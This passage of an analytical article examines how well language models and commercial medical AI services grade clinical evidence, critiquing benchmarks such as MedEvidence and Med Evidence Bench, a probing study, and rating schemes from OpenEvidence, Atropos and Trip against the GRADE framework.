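The heart question also shows a problem with the labels. MedEvidence's annotators recorded both "no difference" and "no significant difference" as "no difference". GRADE users distinguish the two, because a non-significant result may be too imprecise to rule out a useful benefit. DeepSeek V3's "uncertain effect" was arguably the better answer, even if its reason was weak. The models' most common confusion was between "uncertain effect" and "no difference", so some of their errors may be errors in the answer key.

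A review can contain mistakes. The cholera review discussed earlier is one of the 100 in MedEvidence. One question asks about the risk of cholera two years after two doses of Dukoral "with or without a booster dose", and the answer key gives "lower". According to the source abstracts, one trial followed people for only about 18 weeks. In the other, two doses had no effect (an efficacy of −4%), and protection of 61% appeared only after the booster. The studies therefore don't show that two doses without a booster protect against cholera for two years. DeepSeek V3 picked out these figures but compared two doses with three instead of with a placebo, and answered "higher". Its answer was wrong, but a person reading its reasons would have found a weakness in the review's claim.

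*Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (Bobrovitz, 2025) describes an automated system that repeated and updated 12 Cochrane reviews in two days. The system found a median of two eligible studies per review that the original reviewers had probably missed. In the new analyses, a result became significant in two reviews and lost significance in one. A benchmark that scored the system against the original reviews would have counted those three changes as errors.

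Cochrane reviews are still a better answer key than most, because the reviewers publish their methods and data so that others can check them. But when a model disagrees with a review, someone should find out why before counting the answer as wrong. Doing this for thousands of questions would be slow, but checking a sample would show what share of the disagreements are model errors.

A system with internet access can also get a high score by finding the review. That is sensible when answering a question about a patient, but it doesn't show how the system would handle a question that nobody has reviewed. Access to the review also doesn't guarantee that the system's answers will agree with it. When Jung and colleagues tested OpenEvidence, a service for doctors, without blocking Cochrane, 50.8% of its answers contained at least one statement that contradicted the review.

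MedEvidence also doesn't measure whether a model's conclusions express the right degree of confidence. Cochrane reviewers use "may" to signal low certainty, but the annotators recorded both "reduces" and "may reduce" as "lower", so a model could match every answer in the benchmark and still present weak evidence as settled.

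## Stating how strong the evidence is: a test of 22 models

One could tell a model to grade the evidence for each of its claims and print the grade beside the claim. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) tested in June 2026 whether such grades would be meaningful, using 22 models that anyone can download. The models had 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters (the numerical weights that training adjusts). Twelve were general models, six had extra medical training, and four had extra training in step-by-step reasoning.

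The study draws on 45,134 short clinical claims from six public sources. Of these, 20,611 have a grade for strength of evidence (high, moderate, low or very low). Each model received 3,093 of the graded claims, one at a time and without the studies behind them, and had to assign each claim one of the four grades. A second version of the prompt added eight examples with their correct grades.

With the first prompt, six models gave unusable answers because they ignored the format or gave nearly every claim the same grade. The median score for the other 16 was 22.2%, below the 25% expected from random guessing, and the examples didn't help (21.8%).

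A model could score below 25% by favouring "high", because nearly half of the test claims were "low" and only 77 were "high". Such a score therefore doesn't mean that the model had the grades backwards. The correlation between stated and correct grades is more informative, and for the median model it was −0.03, practically zero.

### Reading a grade from inside the model

A model's internal calculations can contain information that never reaches its answer. As a model processes a sentence, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for each piece of text. Tayebi Arasteh recorded the activations at the last piece of each claim, when the model had processed the whole claim, and trained a linear probe on them. The probe is a separate and very simple formula, with its own set of weights for each grade:

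score for a grade = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

The h's are the activations. A fitting procedure adjusts the weights w and the constant b, using 14,425 claims with known grades, until the correct grade tends to get the highest score. The language model itself doesn't change.

The median probe picked the correct grade for 47.0% of the test claims, about 25 percentage points higher than the models' own answers. Tayebi Arasteh concludes that the models carry a signal of evidence strength that they "do not express".

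The probe has an advantage in this comparison because it was trained on 14,425 graded claims, while the models were given eight at most. It could learn from its training data that about half the claims are graded "low", and always answering "low" would have scored 48.5%, slightly more than the probe did.

Tayebi Arasteh's main measure, AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), gives no credit for this. AUROC is the probability that, when scoring claims for a certain grade, the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen claim that has the grade than to one that doesn't. A perfect probe gets 100%, and a probe that guesses at random or treats every claim alike gets 50%. Averaged over the four grades, the median probe reached 71.8%, so it had learned something about the claims.

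### Mostly vocabulary

A program that only counted words and short strings of letters reached 78.9%, well above the median probe. Adding the activations to these counts lowered the score by 5.6 points on average and did not raise it for any of the 22 models. This suggests that the information the probe found in the activations was largely available in the wording.

The "high" grade was probably the easiest to spot, because most "high" claims came from a catalogue of overturned medical practices, whose entries have a median length of 130 words. Nearly all the other claims were findings from single trials, with a median of 22 words. If the probe recognised every "high" claim, its average for the other three grades would be (4 × 71.8 − 100) / 3, or about 62%. That fits the study's AUROC of 59.9% when the probe graded claims within a single source.

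The probe also failed to generalize to grading systems it wasn't trained on. The grades came from three systems, and a probe trained on two of them scored 52.0% on the third, no better than one trained on shuffled grades. On medical topics left out of training, the median score was 58.0%, with a range from 38.7% for excessive alcohol use to 100% for cardiovascular disease. The score for cardiovascular disease was perfect because the grades of those claims could be inferred from their source.

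Larger models did no better. The AUROC was 75.7% for the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, and 70.4% for a version with 14 billion parameters. Tayebi Arasteh suggests that small models' activations stay closer to the wording. But larger models also produce more activations, so the probe had more weights to fit from the same number of examples and may have fitted noise.

A simpler probe, which only had to separate weak claims ("low" or "very low") from stronger ones, reached a median AUROC of 69.2%, meaning it would give a random weak claim a higher "weak" score than a random stronger one about 69% of the time. Tayebi Arasteh proposes putting a check like this, or a text classifier that needs equally little compute, between models and clinicians. That seems premature, because the probe's median accuracy was 70.6%, while flagging every claim as weak would have scored 72.9%.

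### Where the correct grades came from

Some of the fault may lie with the answer key, because very few of the grades came from anything like GRADE.

| Source of the claims | Graded claims | How they got their grade |
|---|---|---|
| Trialstreamer, an automated database of randomised trials | 19,870 | A program's estimate of each trial's risk of bias |
| Catalogue of medical reversals | 395 | "High" by default |
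| Community Preventive Services Task Force (US) | 224 | The strength of the panel's finding |
| US Preventive Services Task Force | 122 | The panel's letter grade |

Trialstreamer supplied 96% of the graded claims. Its program rates most trials as low risk of bias, so a fixed cut-off would have put almost all of them into one grade. Tayebi Arasteh instead ranked the trials and graded the top quarter "moderate", the middle half "low" and the bottom quarter "very low". A claim's grade therefore depends partly on which other trials are in the database. GRADE assessors, by contrast, rate all the evidence on an outcome, and risk of bias is only one factor they consider.

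One "very low" claim is "Polished surfaces showed insignificantly higher surface roughness than glazed surfaces." Nobody could tell from this sentence how well the researchers ran the trial. The study did not compare the models with people, but an expert in GRADE would probably have done badly too.

The letter grades have a different problem. Tayebi Arasteh converted A to "high", B to "moderate", C to "low", and both D and I to "very low". But the US Preventive Services Task Force gives a D when it is at least moderately certain that a service has no net benefit or does more harm than good, and an I when the evidence is insufficient. Giving both the same rating treats good evidence against a service as insufficient evidence, and confuses certainty with the strength of a recommendation.

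Tayebi Arasteh acknowledges that fitting the systems onto one scale took judgement, and that better prompts might have produced better grades. The models were also far behind the best ones available in mid-2026. Tayebi Arasteh couldn't have probed the leading models, because the companies behind them don't provide access to activations, but could have asked them to state a grade. GPT-5 did poorly at this in Wang and Chen's test, where it wasn't given the studies either. So a grade that a model states from memory deserves little trust, although Tayebi Arasteh's study can't show how much of the failure was due to the models.

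### Strong evidence and truth

Tayebi Arasteh also tested whether the probe was detecting true claims instead of well-supported ones. The two often go together, but a well-supported claim can still be false. *GRADE Certainty Ratings*, a guidance paper from the group that maintains GRADE, explains certainty as confidence that the true effect lies on one side of a threshold or within a range. If a hundred claims each deserve 95% confidence, about five will be false, even if all were graded correctly.

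This happens in medical reversals, where a later, usually better, trial finds that an established practice is ineffective or no better than what it replaced. Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019), in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, identified 396 reversals, and Tayebi Arasteh used 395. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* counted 64 reversals in 495 randomised trials of established practices, published over ten years in leading cancer journals, or about one for every eight trials.

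One of the 395 is about lockable boxes for pesticides. Self-poisoning with pesticides is common in rural Asia, and restricting access to them had reduced suicides in some countries. The World Health Organization recommended that farming households keep their pesticides in locked boxes. A trial in rural Sri Lanka then compared 27,091 households that were given boxes with 26,291 that carried on as usual. There were 293 self-poisonings per 100,000 people with boxes and 318 without, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.33).

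The trial changed the evidence about the boxes but not how well they worked. Anyone who graded the practice earlier could only have used the evidence available then. Similarly, a low grade doesn't make a claim false, since later trials may confirm it.

The boxes are a less convincing example of *strong* evidence for a false claim. Most of the earlier evidence seems to have been about restricting access in general, and locking a pesticide in a box at home, where a family member has the key, is a different intervention from taking it off the market. A GRADE assessor would probably have lowered the rating for indirectness. The default grade of "high" wrongly equates the boxes' influential endorsement with high-certainty evidence.

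The trial also doesn't show that the claim is false. The risk ratio was 293/318, or 0.92, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.78 to 1.09, calculated from the p-value. The boxes may therefore do nothing, but the trial didn't rule out a reduction of about a fifth. Other reversals can be uncertain too. For 41 of the 64 in cancer care, the researchers found no meta-analysis that could confirm or refute the result.

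The text the models had to grade included the old belief, but it also described the Sri Lankan trial, gave its result and ended by calling it a reversal. A model that answered "high" because of this large trial would have matched the answer key for the wrong reason.

Tayebi Arasteh built a balanced set of claims in which the strength of the evidence for a claim was unrelated to whether the claim was true. A direction in the activations that tracked evidence grade predicted truth no better than chance (AUROC 50.4%) and lay at a right angle to the direction that tracked truth. This is weak evidence that models represent the two separately, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to a right angle. Almost all the "low" claims in the balanced set also came from one source and the "high" claims from others, so the "grade" direction may only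 have tracked writing style.

### Grading with the studies available

Models do better when they can read the evidence. In *GUIDE*, Lin, Di and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4.1 the evidence behind four eye-care guidelines from NICE, which writes England's national guidelines. Working alone, GPT-4.1 matched NICE's certainty ratings 68.8% of the time. Agreement rose to 86.1% when DeepSeek-R1 rated the same evidence independently and a specialist could settle disagreements and correct the ratings.

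GPT-4.1 had particular trouble assessing risk of bias. It often rated a trial as having properly hidden its treatment assignments because the word "sealed" appeared, while the experts noticed that other necessary details were missing. The specialist could catch such errors, but the system mainly referred judgments to the specialist when the two models disagreed, so a mistake that both made could go unnoticed.

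NICE had published these guidelines before GPT-4.1 came out, so some of the agreement may come from memorization. Lin and colleagues also tested newer guidelines, but there the system searched for its own studies, and the researchers couldn't compare its certainty ratings directly with NICE's. More broadly, *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well* (2026) found that studies of these models rarely had safeguards that a reader could verify.

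In *MetaRigor*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) compared several automated systems using ratings that two researchers had agreed on. The systems included Codex and OpenHands, which are general-purpose agents; meta-pipe, which is designed for systematic reviews; and the team's own system, also called MetaRigor. In MetaRigor, a "task contract" specifies what the model must judge and which facts it may use, while ordinary code applies any rule that can be written down. The team also tested MetaRigor with each of these parts removed.

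| System | Agreement on GRADE's five reasons for lowering certainty | Agreement on how far to lower it | Average error, in levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| meta-pipe | 57.8% | 31% | 0.99 |
| OpenHands | 60.6% | 35% | 0.73 |
| Codex | 62.2% | 45% | 0.59 |
| MetaRigor without coded rules | 68.8% | 46% | 0.60 |
| MetaRigor without task contract | 70.6% | 45% | 0.45 |
| MetaRigor | 80.2% | 55% | 0.41 |

Even the best system disagreed with the researchers on the total reduction 45% of the time, though usually by a small amount. Adding up the reductions isn't purely mechanical, because two reasons can reflect the same problem. MetaRigor's code therefore sets limits and lets the model choose a whole number between them:

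smallest total = the largest minimum reduction for any one reason

largest total = the sum of the maximum reductions, capped at 3

If risk of bias and inconsistency each call for a reduction of one level, and nothing else does, the total reduction must be one or two levels. The model should choose one level if a single badly run trial is the only reason the results disagree, to avoid penalising the evidence twice for the same problem.

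Fixed rules can do well without a language model. Kamso, Whittle and colleagues (2026) compared automated GRADE judgements with those of reviewers for 374 treatment comparisons. The overall ratings always matched when a comparison had only one study, and matched 96% of the time when it had more. The reviewers were presumably applying similar rules, which would make agreement easier. The GRADE working group has chosen the same approach for its official tool, GRADErater. *AI-enabled GRADE* (Sousa-Pinto, Marques-Cruz and colleagues, 2026) describes a first version that applies decision rules under human oversight, with generative AI features to follow.

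*GRADE Meets AI* (Guyatt, 2026) lists choices that reviewers must make before a machine can rate certainty, including the PICO question and the threshold that the effect has to pass. The threshold can change the rating. In the cholera review discussed earlier, two doses of Shanchol cut cases by 37% in the first year, with an interval from 15% to 53%. Given this result, one can be highly certain that the vaccine prevents some cholera, but much less certain that it prevents at least 30% of cases. A model asked to grade "Shanchol prevents cholera", with no threshold and no studies, can only guess which of these two claims the user means.

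## Showing a grade beside the answer: three rating systems

Several medical question-answering services now show a rating beside each answer. Their models search for studies before writing, whereas the models in Tayebi Arasteh's test had to grade from memory. The rating can describe either the evidence or the answer. Evidence quality is how far the studies can be trusted and how directly they bear on the question. Answer quality is how well the text addresses the question and reflects those studies, including their weaknesses. An answer can rate well on one and badly on the other, for example if it misreports an excellent trial.

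Atropos Health's badge mainly indicates whether an answer matches its sources. OpenEvidence grades the evidence with a letter, and Trip Database scores the evidence and the answer separately.

### A green badge for a matching source

Atropos Health, a company in New York, produces studies from patients' medical records in response to doctors' questions. Baldwin, Dinh and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing Answered with Evidence*, describe its badge. A service retrieves material and writes an answer, and then a language model answers three yes-or-no questions:

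- Does the retrieved material directly answer the user's question?
- Does the material at least relate to the question, for example by covering the same disease or drug?
- Does the answer rely only on that material, without adding to it or contradicting it?

The badge is green if all three checks return a yes. It is yellow if the answer sticks to the material, but the material relates to the question without directly answering it. Every other combination is red.

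Baldwin and colleagues tried this on 2,972 questions that doctors and researchers sent to Atropos between 2022 and 2025. System, a service that searches PubMed, received a green grade for 44.6% of them. Alexandria, Atropos's library of studies from health records and insurance claims, received green for 50.1%. Perplexity, a general search service that the researchers restricted to academic publications, answered 1,739 of the questions and received green for 21.3%.

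A green badge does not reflect study quality, because none of the three questions concerns how researchers ran a study or how many patients took part. An accurate summary of a 12-patient case series can therefore be green. Baldwin and colleagues nevertheless describe green answers as areas of "well-established evidence". This is a particular problem for Alexandria, because studies drawn from health records are observational, and GRADE assessors would normally start them at low certainty for a question about treatment.

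The colour also depends heavily on the search. System and Perplexity both draw on published research, so they should mostly agree if green reflects the state of the evidence. Both earned green for 11.1% of the questions they shared and neither did for 45.3%, so they agreed on about 56%. Chance alone would produce about 53% agreement, given how often each earned green, so the kappa is only about 0.07.

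This makes yellow hard to interpret. A yellow badge may only mean that one search missed the right paper, but Baldwin and colleagues treat it as a sign of a research gap that a new study could fill, and Atropos's business is producing such studies. The researchers conclude that published sources alone leave about 55% of questions inadequately addressed, which is roughly System's failure rate. But their figures show that at least one of System and Perplexity earned green for about 55% of the shared questions, so neither did for the remaining 45%.

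All five authors work for Atropos, one of them also at Stanford, and the company's own library, Alexandria, scored highest. That lead nearly disappears on the questions that all three services answered, where the paper's overlap figures imply green rates of 44.9% for Alexandria and 44.5% for System. This means Alexandria earned green for about 57% of the remaining questions. Baldwin and colleagues say they chose the shared questions at random, but chance would almost never produce a gap that large, and they don't explain it.

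The choice of questions may also have favoured Alexandria. The questions came from Atropos's users, and the library consists of studies that answered earlier users' questions. Some of those studies may have been made to answer questions used in the test, and the paper doesn't mention excluding them.

One language model did all the judging. Baldwin and colleagues acknowledge that this could introduce bias and suggest using several models. The SourceCheckup researchers compared their checker's judgements with doctors' judgements, but Baldwin and colleagues report no such comparison.

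### A letter for the evidence

OpenEvidence, a medical search engine and chatbot for clinicians, announced its EvidenceGrade feature on 10 July 2026. Its founder, Daniel Nadler, outlined the procedure in Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence launches medical AI copilot feature that grades medical evidence*.

1. The system decides whether a question is suitable for grading.
2. It scores every paper it has retrieved for quality, certainty and relevance.
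3. A model trained for the task weighs the study designs, how far the results agree, how precise they are and how directly they apply to the question.
4. The result appears beside the answer as a letter.

| Grade | Level of evidence | What earns it |
|---|---|---|
| A | The best that study designs can achieve for the question | Randomised trials, rigorous systematic reviews, well-run prospective cohorts or registries, or current evidence-based guidelines with strong recommendations |
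| B | Moderate | Suitable designs with notable limitations, such as modest samples, moderate imprecision, surrogate outcomes or observational evidence about a treatment |
| C | Limited | Narrative reviews, expert opinion, or stronger designs with several serious limitations |
| D | Minimal | Case reports, case series, preclinical research or reasoning from mechanism |
| U | Ungraded | The system could not assign a grade |

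A surrogate outcome is a measurement that stands in for what patients care about, such as blood pressure for strokes.

The four letters don't correspond to GRADE's four levels. An observational study of a treatment can earn a B, described as moderate, while GRADE assessors would usually start it at low. If a randomised trial would be unethical, a good cohort study might even earn an A as the best possible evidence. GRADE assessors make no such allowance, because the lack of an alternative doesn't make a cohort study's estimate more accurate. OpenEvidence's definition works better for questions about how a disease usually progresses, because cohort studies answer these well and GRADE assessors also start them at high.

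OpenEvidence does not appear to have published a validation of the grades, such as a comparison with ratings by trained reviewers. A doctor therefore can't know how often an expert would have given a C to an answer graded B. OpenEvidence (2026) calls the feature "a starting point" in its press release and expects to improve it with clinicians' help. But in the same release it presents the grades as a measure of how safely physicians can apply the evidence in practice, which is a strong claim to make without a published validation.

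iatroX's *EvidenceGrade vs GRADE*, a blog post from a competitor, reports that OpenEvidence's own account of the method admits several weaknesses. The search can miss studies, especially those with negative results. The system can mistake several papers on the same patients for independent evidence, or count a trial twice because it also appears in a meta-analysis. A rival's summary is weak evidence of what OpenEvidence has admitted, but the risk is real, since GPT-5.5 counted two papers from one migraine trial as independent.

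### Two scores instead of one

Trip Database is a British search engine for medical evidence. In June 2025 it launched AskTrip, which answers clinical questions from the documents it finds, and rated each answer by the type of source used. Trip Database's *Understanding the strength of evidence in our clinical Q&A system* (2025) explains that up-to-date guidelines from bodies such as NICE counted as "essential", and systematic reviews and key primary studies as "desirable". But a model could write a poor answer from excellent sources and still get a high rating.

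In April 2026 Trip Database announced a replacement, the Answer Score, which has two scales from 1 to 3. Evidence Strength borrows from GRADE and is based on the type of study, how far the studies agree and how directly they address the question. It also uses Trip's existing quality scores, so a badly run trial or a weak guideline scores lower. Answer Quality depends on whether the answer addresses the question, represents the evidence faithfully and draws conclusions of the right strength.

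Trip's example is whether 10% salicylic acid in yellow soft paraffin is the same as ordinary petroleum jelly. AskTrip found no direct comparison, and the closest article covered a different concentration for an unrelated condition, so Evidence Strength was 1. But Answer Quality was 3 because the answer correctly explained that salicylic acid breaks down the outer layer of skin, which petroleum jelly alone doesn't do, and disclosed the lack of comparative studies.

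Trip planned to release the score in early May. Trip Database's *AskTrip turns one today* (2026) announced its release on 25 June, under the name Answer Confidence. Besides the two scores, the new display had a colour-coded overall rating, which caused problems within weeks.

A clinician asked AskTrip about radiation therapy for osteoarthritis. The cautious summary described the evidence as limited and indirect and the treatment as investigational. A green box beside it was labelled "Good". According to Trip Database (2026), the clinician and a medical student first thought the green meant that AskTrip favoured the treatment more than another tool they were comparing it with did. They eventually realised that "Good" referred to confidence in the cautious answer. One reader commented that green means safe to proceed. A librarian wrote that the misreading was hardly surprising, because Trip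 already used colours to show where a document falls in the evidence hierarchy.

This is only one incident, but the problem was predictable, because a single rating can't distinguish a good answer about weak evidence from a poor answer about strong evidence. If Trip had averaged its two scores, an answer with 1 for evidence and 3 for quality would have received the same 2 as an answer with 3 for evidence and 1 for quality, even though a doctor should treat them very differently.

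Trip removed the colour and the overall rating in early September. Trip Database's *User feedback on the AskTrip Answer Score* (2026) describes the current display, which shows "Evidence base" and "Answer quality" separately in a neutral design. This display is close to what Trip had announced in April. The Atropos badge still has the problem that Trip fixed, because a doctor who asks whether a treatment works could easily take a green badge for a yes, even when the answer is no.

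AskTrip also has a page showing how it reached each answer. *Lifting the Lid* (Trip Database, 2026) works through a question about Aquablation, which removes excess prostate tissue with a jet of water. The searches returned 292 results, or 202 after AskTrip removed duplicates. It scored each document for relevance, prioritised 26, extracted evidence from 10 and cited 8. Both final scores were 3 out of 3.

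The page lets a user catch a misread question or a poor search, which a letter grade alone does not. It also shows how much depends on earlier steps, such as removing duplicates. That step ensures that a document found by three searches counts only once, but it doesn't account for systematic reviews that include the same trials. The Aquablation answer relied on several reviews of treatments for the same condition, and the explanation of its evidence score cited improvements reported in multiple reviews. Some of that agreement may come from shared patients.

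Trip describes the scores as practical signals that don't replace formal appraisal. Its posts about the scores include no comparison with experts' ratings, so the scores' accuracy is as uncertain as that of OpenEvidence's letter grades.

### When no study answers the question

Hardly anyone would doubt the answer to the salicylic acid question. One ointment contains an active drug and the other doesn't, and nobody needs a trial to establish that. A score of 1 for evidence is accurate in that no study compared the two, but a reader could take it to mean that the answer is doubtful.

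The other systems would handle this answer worse. The nearest article concerned the same drug, so Answered with Evidence might give a yellow badge. If the model explained the chemistry from its training instead of the article, the badge would be red. A model that correctly reports finding nothing relevant would also get red, just like a model that invented a result. EvidenceGrade might give a D for reasoning from mechanism, or a U. GRADE assessors rate a body of evidence, so if there are no studies, they normally just report that they found none.

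A low score can also result from applying the wrong standard. On Trip's blog, jrbtrip described a question AskTrip received in 2026 about how sexual rights differ from reproductive rights. AskTrip gave a sensible distinction, then criticised its sources for lacking "exhaustive empirical validation". An experiment can't validate a definition as it can a treatment, so readers need to know whose definition it is and who disagrees.

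Another of the three asked how these rights compare across countries. AskTrip answered largely from studies of sexual health services, which concern access to care more than legal rights. The same post points out that "limited evidence" can mean that nobody has done the research, that the database doesn't hold it or that the search failed to find it. If the research doesn't exist, a doctor has to decide without it, but if the search failed, looking elsewhere may settle the question.

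Some questions are also too ambiguous to grade. In AskTrip's 20,000th question, the user asked for the differential diagnoses (the conditions that doctors need to tell apart) "for achondroplasia in paediatric patients with chronic constipation". Achondroplasia is a genetic condition that causes short stature. The user could have wanted to know which conditions resemble achondroplasia, what causes constipation in children or what causes it in children with achondroplasia. Each of these questions has its own evidence, and a model that blended them could cite strong studies without answering the one the user meant.

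Trip's older labels probably could not reveal this kind of mismatch. In an analysis of those first 20,000 questions, 49.7% of answers were labelled "High" or "Good", and the share was the same for the 2,433 questions about staffing, ethics, education and other largely non-clinical subjects. The labels probably came from the rating based on source type, which would score an irrelevant guideline as highly as a relevant one. The shares could therefore match even if AskTrip handled the non-clinical questions less well, and Trip itself cautions that the figures don't show that the answers were equally accurate.

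### One answer rated four ways

An invented example makes the differences easier to see. A doctor asks whether a drug is effective and safe for older people who often get up at night to urinate. The service finds two randomised trials, with 90 patients on the drug and 90 on placebo in total. On average, the drug reduced night-time trips to the toilet by one (95% interval 0.4 to 1.6). Seven people on the drug had a fall, against three on placebo. The service answers:

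"In two randomised trials, the drug reduced night-time urination by about one trip a night."

The companies haven't published enough detail to work out the ratings exactly, but their descriptions suggest these:

| System | Likely rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Answered with Evidence | Green | The trials address the question, and the answer adds nothing to them |
| EvidenceGrade | B | Randomised trials with a modest number of patients |
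| Trip, evidence base | 2 of 3 | Direct and consistent trials, but small ones |
| Trip, answer quality | 1 of 3 | The answer ignores safety and doesn't mention how small the trials were |
| GRADE, night-time trips | Moderate | One level down for imprecision |
| GRADE, falls | Low | Two levels down for very serious imprecision |

The falls are the main concern. Treating the two trials as one gives a risk ratio of 7/3, or about 2.3, with an interval from about 0.6 to 8.7. The drug might prevent some falls or cause many. The answer leaves this out and still gets a green badge. Atropos's criteria test whether the *retrieved material* answers the question and whether the answer stays within that material, but not whether the answer covers the whole question.

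If the model adds that more people fell while taking the drug, but too few to show whether the drug was responsible, Trip's answer quality should rise to 3. The badge stays green, and the B and the GRADE ratings stay the same, since the evidence hasn't changed. If the model instead adds that the drug is cheap, which is true but appears in neither trial, the badge turns red.

Suppose a national guideline strongly recommends the drug because of these same two trials. If the search finds the guideline, the grade could rise from B to A, although the guideline adds no new patient data.

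### What a quick grade leaves out

OpenEvidence says that EvidenceGrade "builds on" GRADE, and Trip calls its evidence score GRADE-inspired. Neither claims to carry out a full GRADE assessment. The GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?* lists minimum requirements for making that claim and discourages modified versions because GRADE was meant to end the confusion caused by competing scales. A busy doctor who sees a four-letter scale called EvidenceGrade may not notice that it differs from GRADE.

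The working group requires a rating for each important outcome, including harms. Assessors can also give an overall rating, which is usually the lowest rating among the outcomes critical to the decision, according to BMJ Best Practice, a reference service for doctors. In the invented example, the overall rating would be low because of the rating for falls. A single B doesn't show that the evidence is weaker for falls than for the benefit. Evidence on harms will often be the weaker of the two, because researchers usually plan a trial to be large enough to measure the benefit, and serious harms tend to be rarer. AskTrip's Aquablation answer had one evidence score for symptom relief, safety and sexual function together. OpenEvidence's announcement doesn't explain how its system combines benefits and harms.

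Giving an A for a guideline's strong recommendation confuses certainty of evidence with strength of recommendation. A panel may strongly recommend a treatment on weak evidence if patients would probably die without it and it is unlikely to hurt them. That can be the right advice, but it doesn't make the evidence strong. Trip's evidence assessment has a similar problem because it includes a judgement of "actionability" alongside directness and consistency.

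GRADE evidence tables should rest on systematic reviews, in which researchers try to find every relevant study, including unpublished ones. The automated systems can grade only what they retrieve. If a search returns four favourable trials and misses three unfavourable ones, the results will look consistent and the grade will be too high. Nadler's list of what EvidenceGrade weighs doesn't include publication bias, which the GRADE Working Group requires assessors to consider explicitly. A system could consider it, but missing studies are hard to detect from a handful of papers chosen for relevance.

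Automated systems also give a grade within seconds, while a guideline panel may argue over one for weeks. Panels can disagree too, but they have to record their reasons for each outcome, so another expert can find the step where they differ. That step is much harder to find when a system gives only a letter and a brief explanation.

The GRADE Working Group is more cautious about its own automated tool, GRADErater. Sousa-Pinto and colleagues report that GRADE experts validated the tool's decision rules, and that the group is now evaluating them and the interface. The team will revise the tool, consult people inside and outside the group, and seek formal approval before launch.

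### The case for grading anyway

OpenEvidence replies that expert teams "can't cover every question that comes up in everyday practice" and that formal reviews cover only a fraction of clinicians' questions. Samuel Finlayson, who leads the company's medical AI work, calls EvidenceGrade a complement to the teams' reviews. The company says it will still show Cochrane reviews and guidelines where they exist.

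This is a good argument. AskTrip's most-viewed answers include one on therapeutic gardens in intensive care and one on scar massage after amputation. No panel is likely to meet about most such questions, and certainly not on the same day. Without a grade, a case report and a large trial can appear as identical footnotes, and a doctor in a hurry may not open either. Even a rough grade that separated large, consistent trials from case reports would help. Telling a B from a C is harder, because it depends on judgements about bias and directness that models often get wrong.

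But the grades are likely to be least reliable where doctors need them most, on questions that no good systematic review covers. The system then has to find and appraise the studies itself, and there may be only a few. When a good review exists, the system can retrieve it and rely on its search and appraisal.

The shortage of expert panels also doesn't explain why OpenEvidence hasn't published a validation of its grades. It already has a partnership with Cochrane, so it could hide newly published reviews from its system and compare each letter grade with the reviewers' ratings for the main benefits and harms. The grades might be more accurate for questions that Cochrane has covered than for those it hasn't, but the comparison would at least show how often the system gives an A to evidence that experts consider weak.

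Researchers could run a separate trial in which doctors are randomly assigned to see the same answers with or without a grade, then say what they would prescribe. Doctors could misread a grade even if experts agreed with it, as the clinician and student misread the green box.

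## Clinical expertise: fitting evidence to one patient and catching errors

A grade describes evidence about groups of people, and a doctor still has to decide whether that evidence fits the patient in the room. EBM leaves this step to clinical expertise. Language models now attempt it too, whenever someone pastes in a set of test results and asks what they mean. Researchers and physicians in China built Med Evidence Bench to test how well models do it, and described it in November 2026 in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*. Physicians wrote its 1,536 items at three levels:

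- Guideline knowledge: 319 multiple-choice questions about what a guideline recommends.
- Standardised scenarios: 852 short cases that state the clinical question and give only the facts needed to answer it.
- Real-world scenarios: 365 complete laboratory reports from Chinese patients, with little background and no stated problem. The model has to notice what is wrong before it can apply any evidence.

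Ten models scored between 0.975 and 0.997 on guideline knowledge, and the weakest missed eight questions. They scored between 0.292 and 0.658 on the standardised scenarios and between 0.182 and 0.447 on the laboratory reports.

### The right rule for the wrong patient

One of the real-world items is about liver scarring in people with fatty liver disease. Doctors often estimate the risk with the FIB-4 index, which they calculate from the patient's age, platelet count and two liver enzymes, AST and ALT:

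FIB-4 = (age × AST) / (platelets × √ALT)

Under a common guideline rule, a FIB-4 index below 1.3 means advanced liver scarring is unlikely, while a higher value calls for a scan of the liver's stiffness. A hypothetical 70-year-old with an AST of 38, an ALT of 36 and a platelet count of 240 has an index of (70 × 38) / (240 × √36), or 1.85, so a model that applies the rule recommends a scan.

That is a mistake because the formula includes age, so older people get high values even with healthy livers. The same blood results would give a 45-year-old a value of only 1.19. Guidelines therefore commonly use a cut-off of 2.0 for people over 65, and this patient is below it. The model applied a real guideline rule to someone the rule doesn't cover, so a citation check would not catch the error.

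The benchmark's physicians broke each expected answer into criteria, weighted them by clinical importance and linked every medical claim to a passage in a guideline or similar source. The patient and the points in this table are invented, but the last column gives the ten models' real average scores on the laboratory reports.

| Stage | What a good answer does | Points available | Points for the mistaken answer | Models' average score |
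|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the information | Picks out the age, enzymes and platelets | 2 | 2 | 0.770 |
| Calculation | Works out a FIB-4 of 1.85 | 3 | 3 | 0.392 |
| Matching evidence | States the cut-off for over-65s and names a source | 3 | 0 | 0.165 |
| Applying evidence | Concludes that advanced scarring is unlikely | 4 | 0 | 0.366 |
| Recommendation | Suggests repeating the test in one to three years | 3 | 0 | 0.160 |

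The mistaken answer has 5 points out of 15, but it keeps none of them. Physicians also listed safety-critical errors for the open-ended items, such as misusing a threshold or altering a test result, and one such error cancels all the points for the item:

Evidence Trace Score = points from items without a safety-critical error / points available in all items

If the model then earned 12 of 15 points on another item, its score for the two would be 12/30, or 0.40. Without the cancellation it would be 17/30, or 0.57. Cancelling the points makes sense, because a doctor gains little from a correct calculation that leads to the wrong advice. But it is also blunt, because it reduces the item to zero both for an unnecessary scan, which takes up a patient's afternoon, and for a changed potassium result, which could lead to a dangerous prescription.

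### How bad the low scores are

The score of 0.165 for matching evidence overstates the problem. To earn those points, a model had to state the rule and name its source, usually a Chinese guideline, although the prompt only asked it to interpret the case. A model that used the 2.0 cut-off without naming a guideline would lose points even though its advice was right. This probably explains why all ten models scored higher on applying evidence than on matching it.

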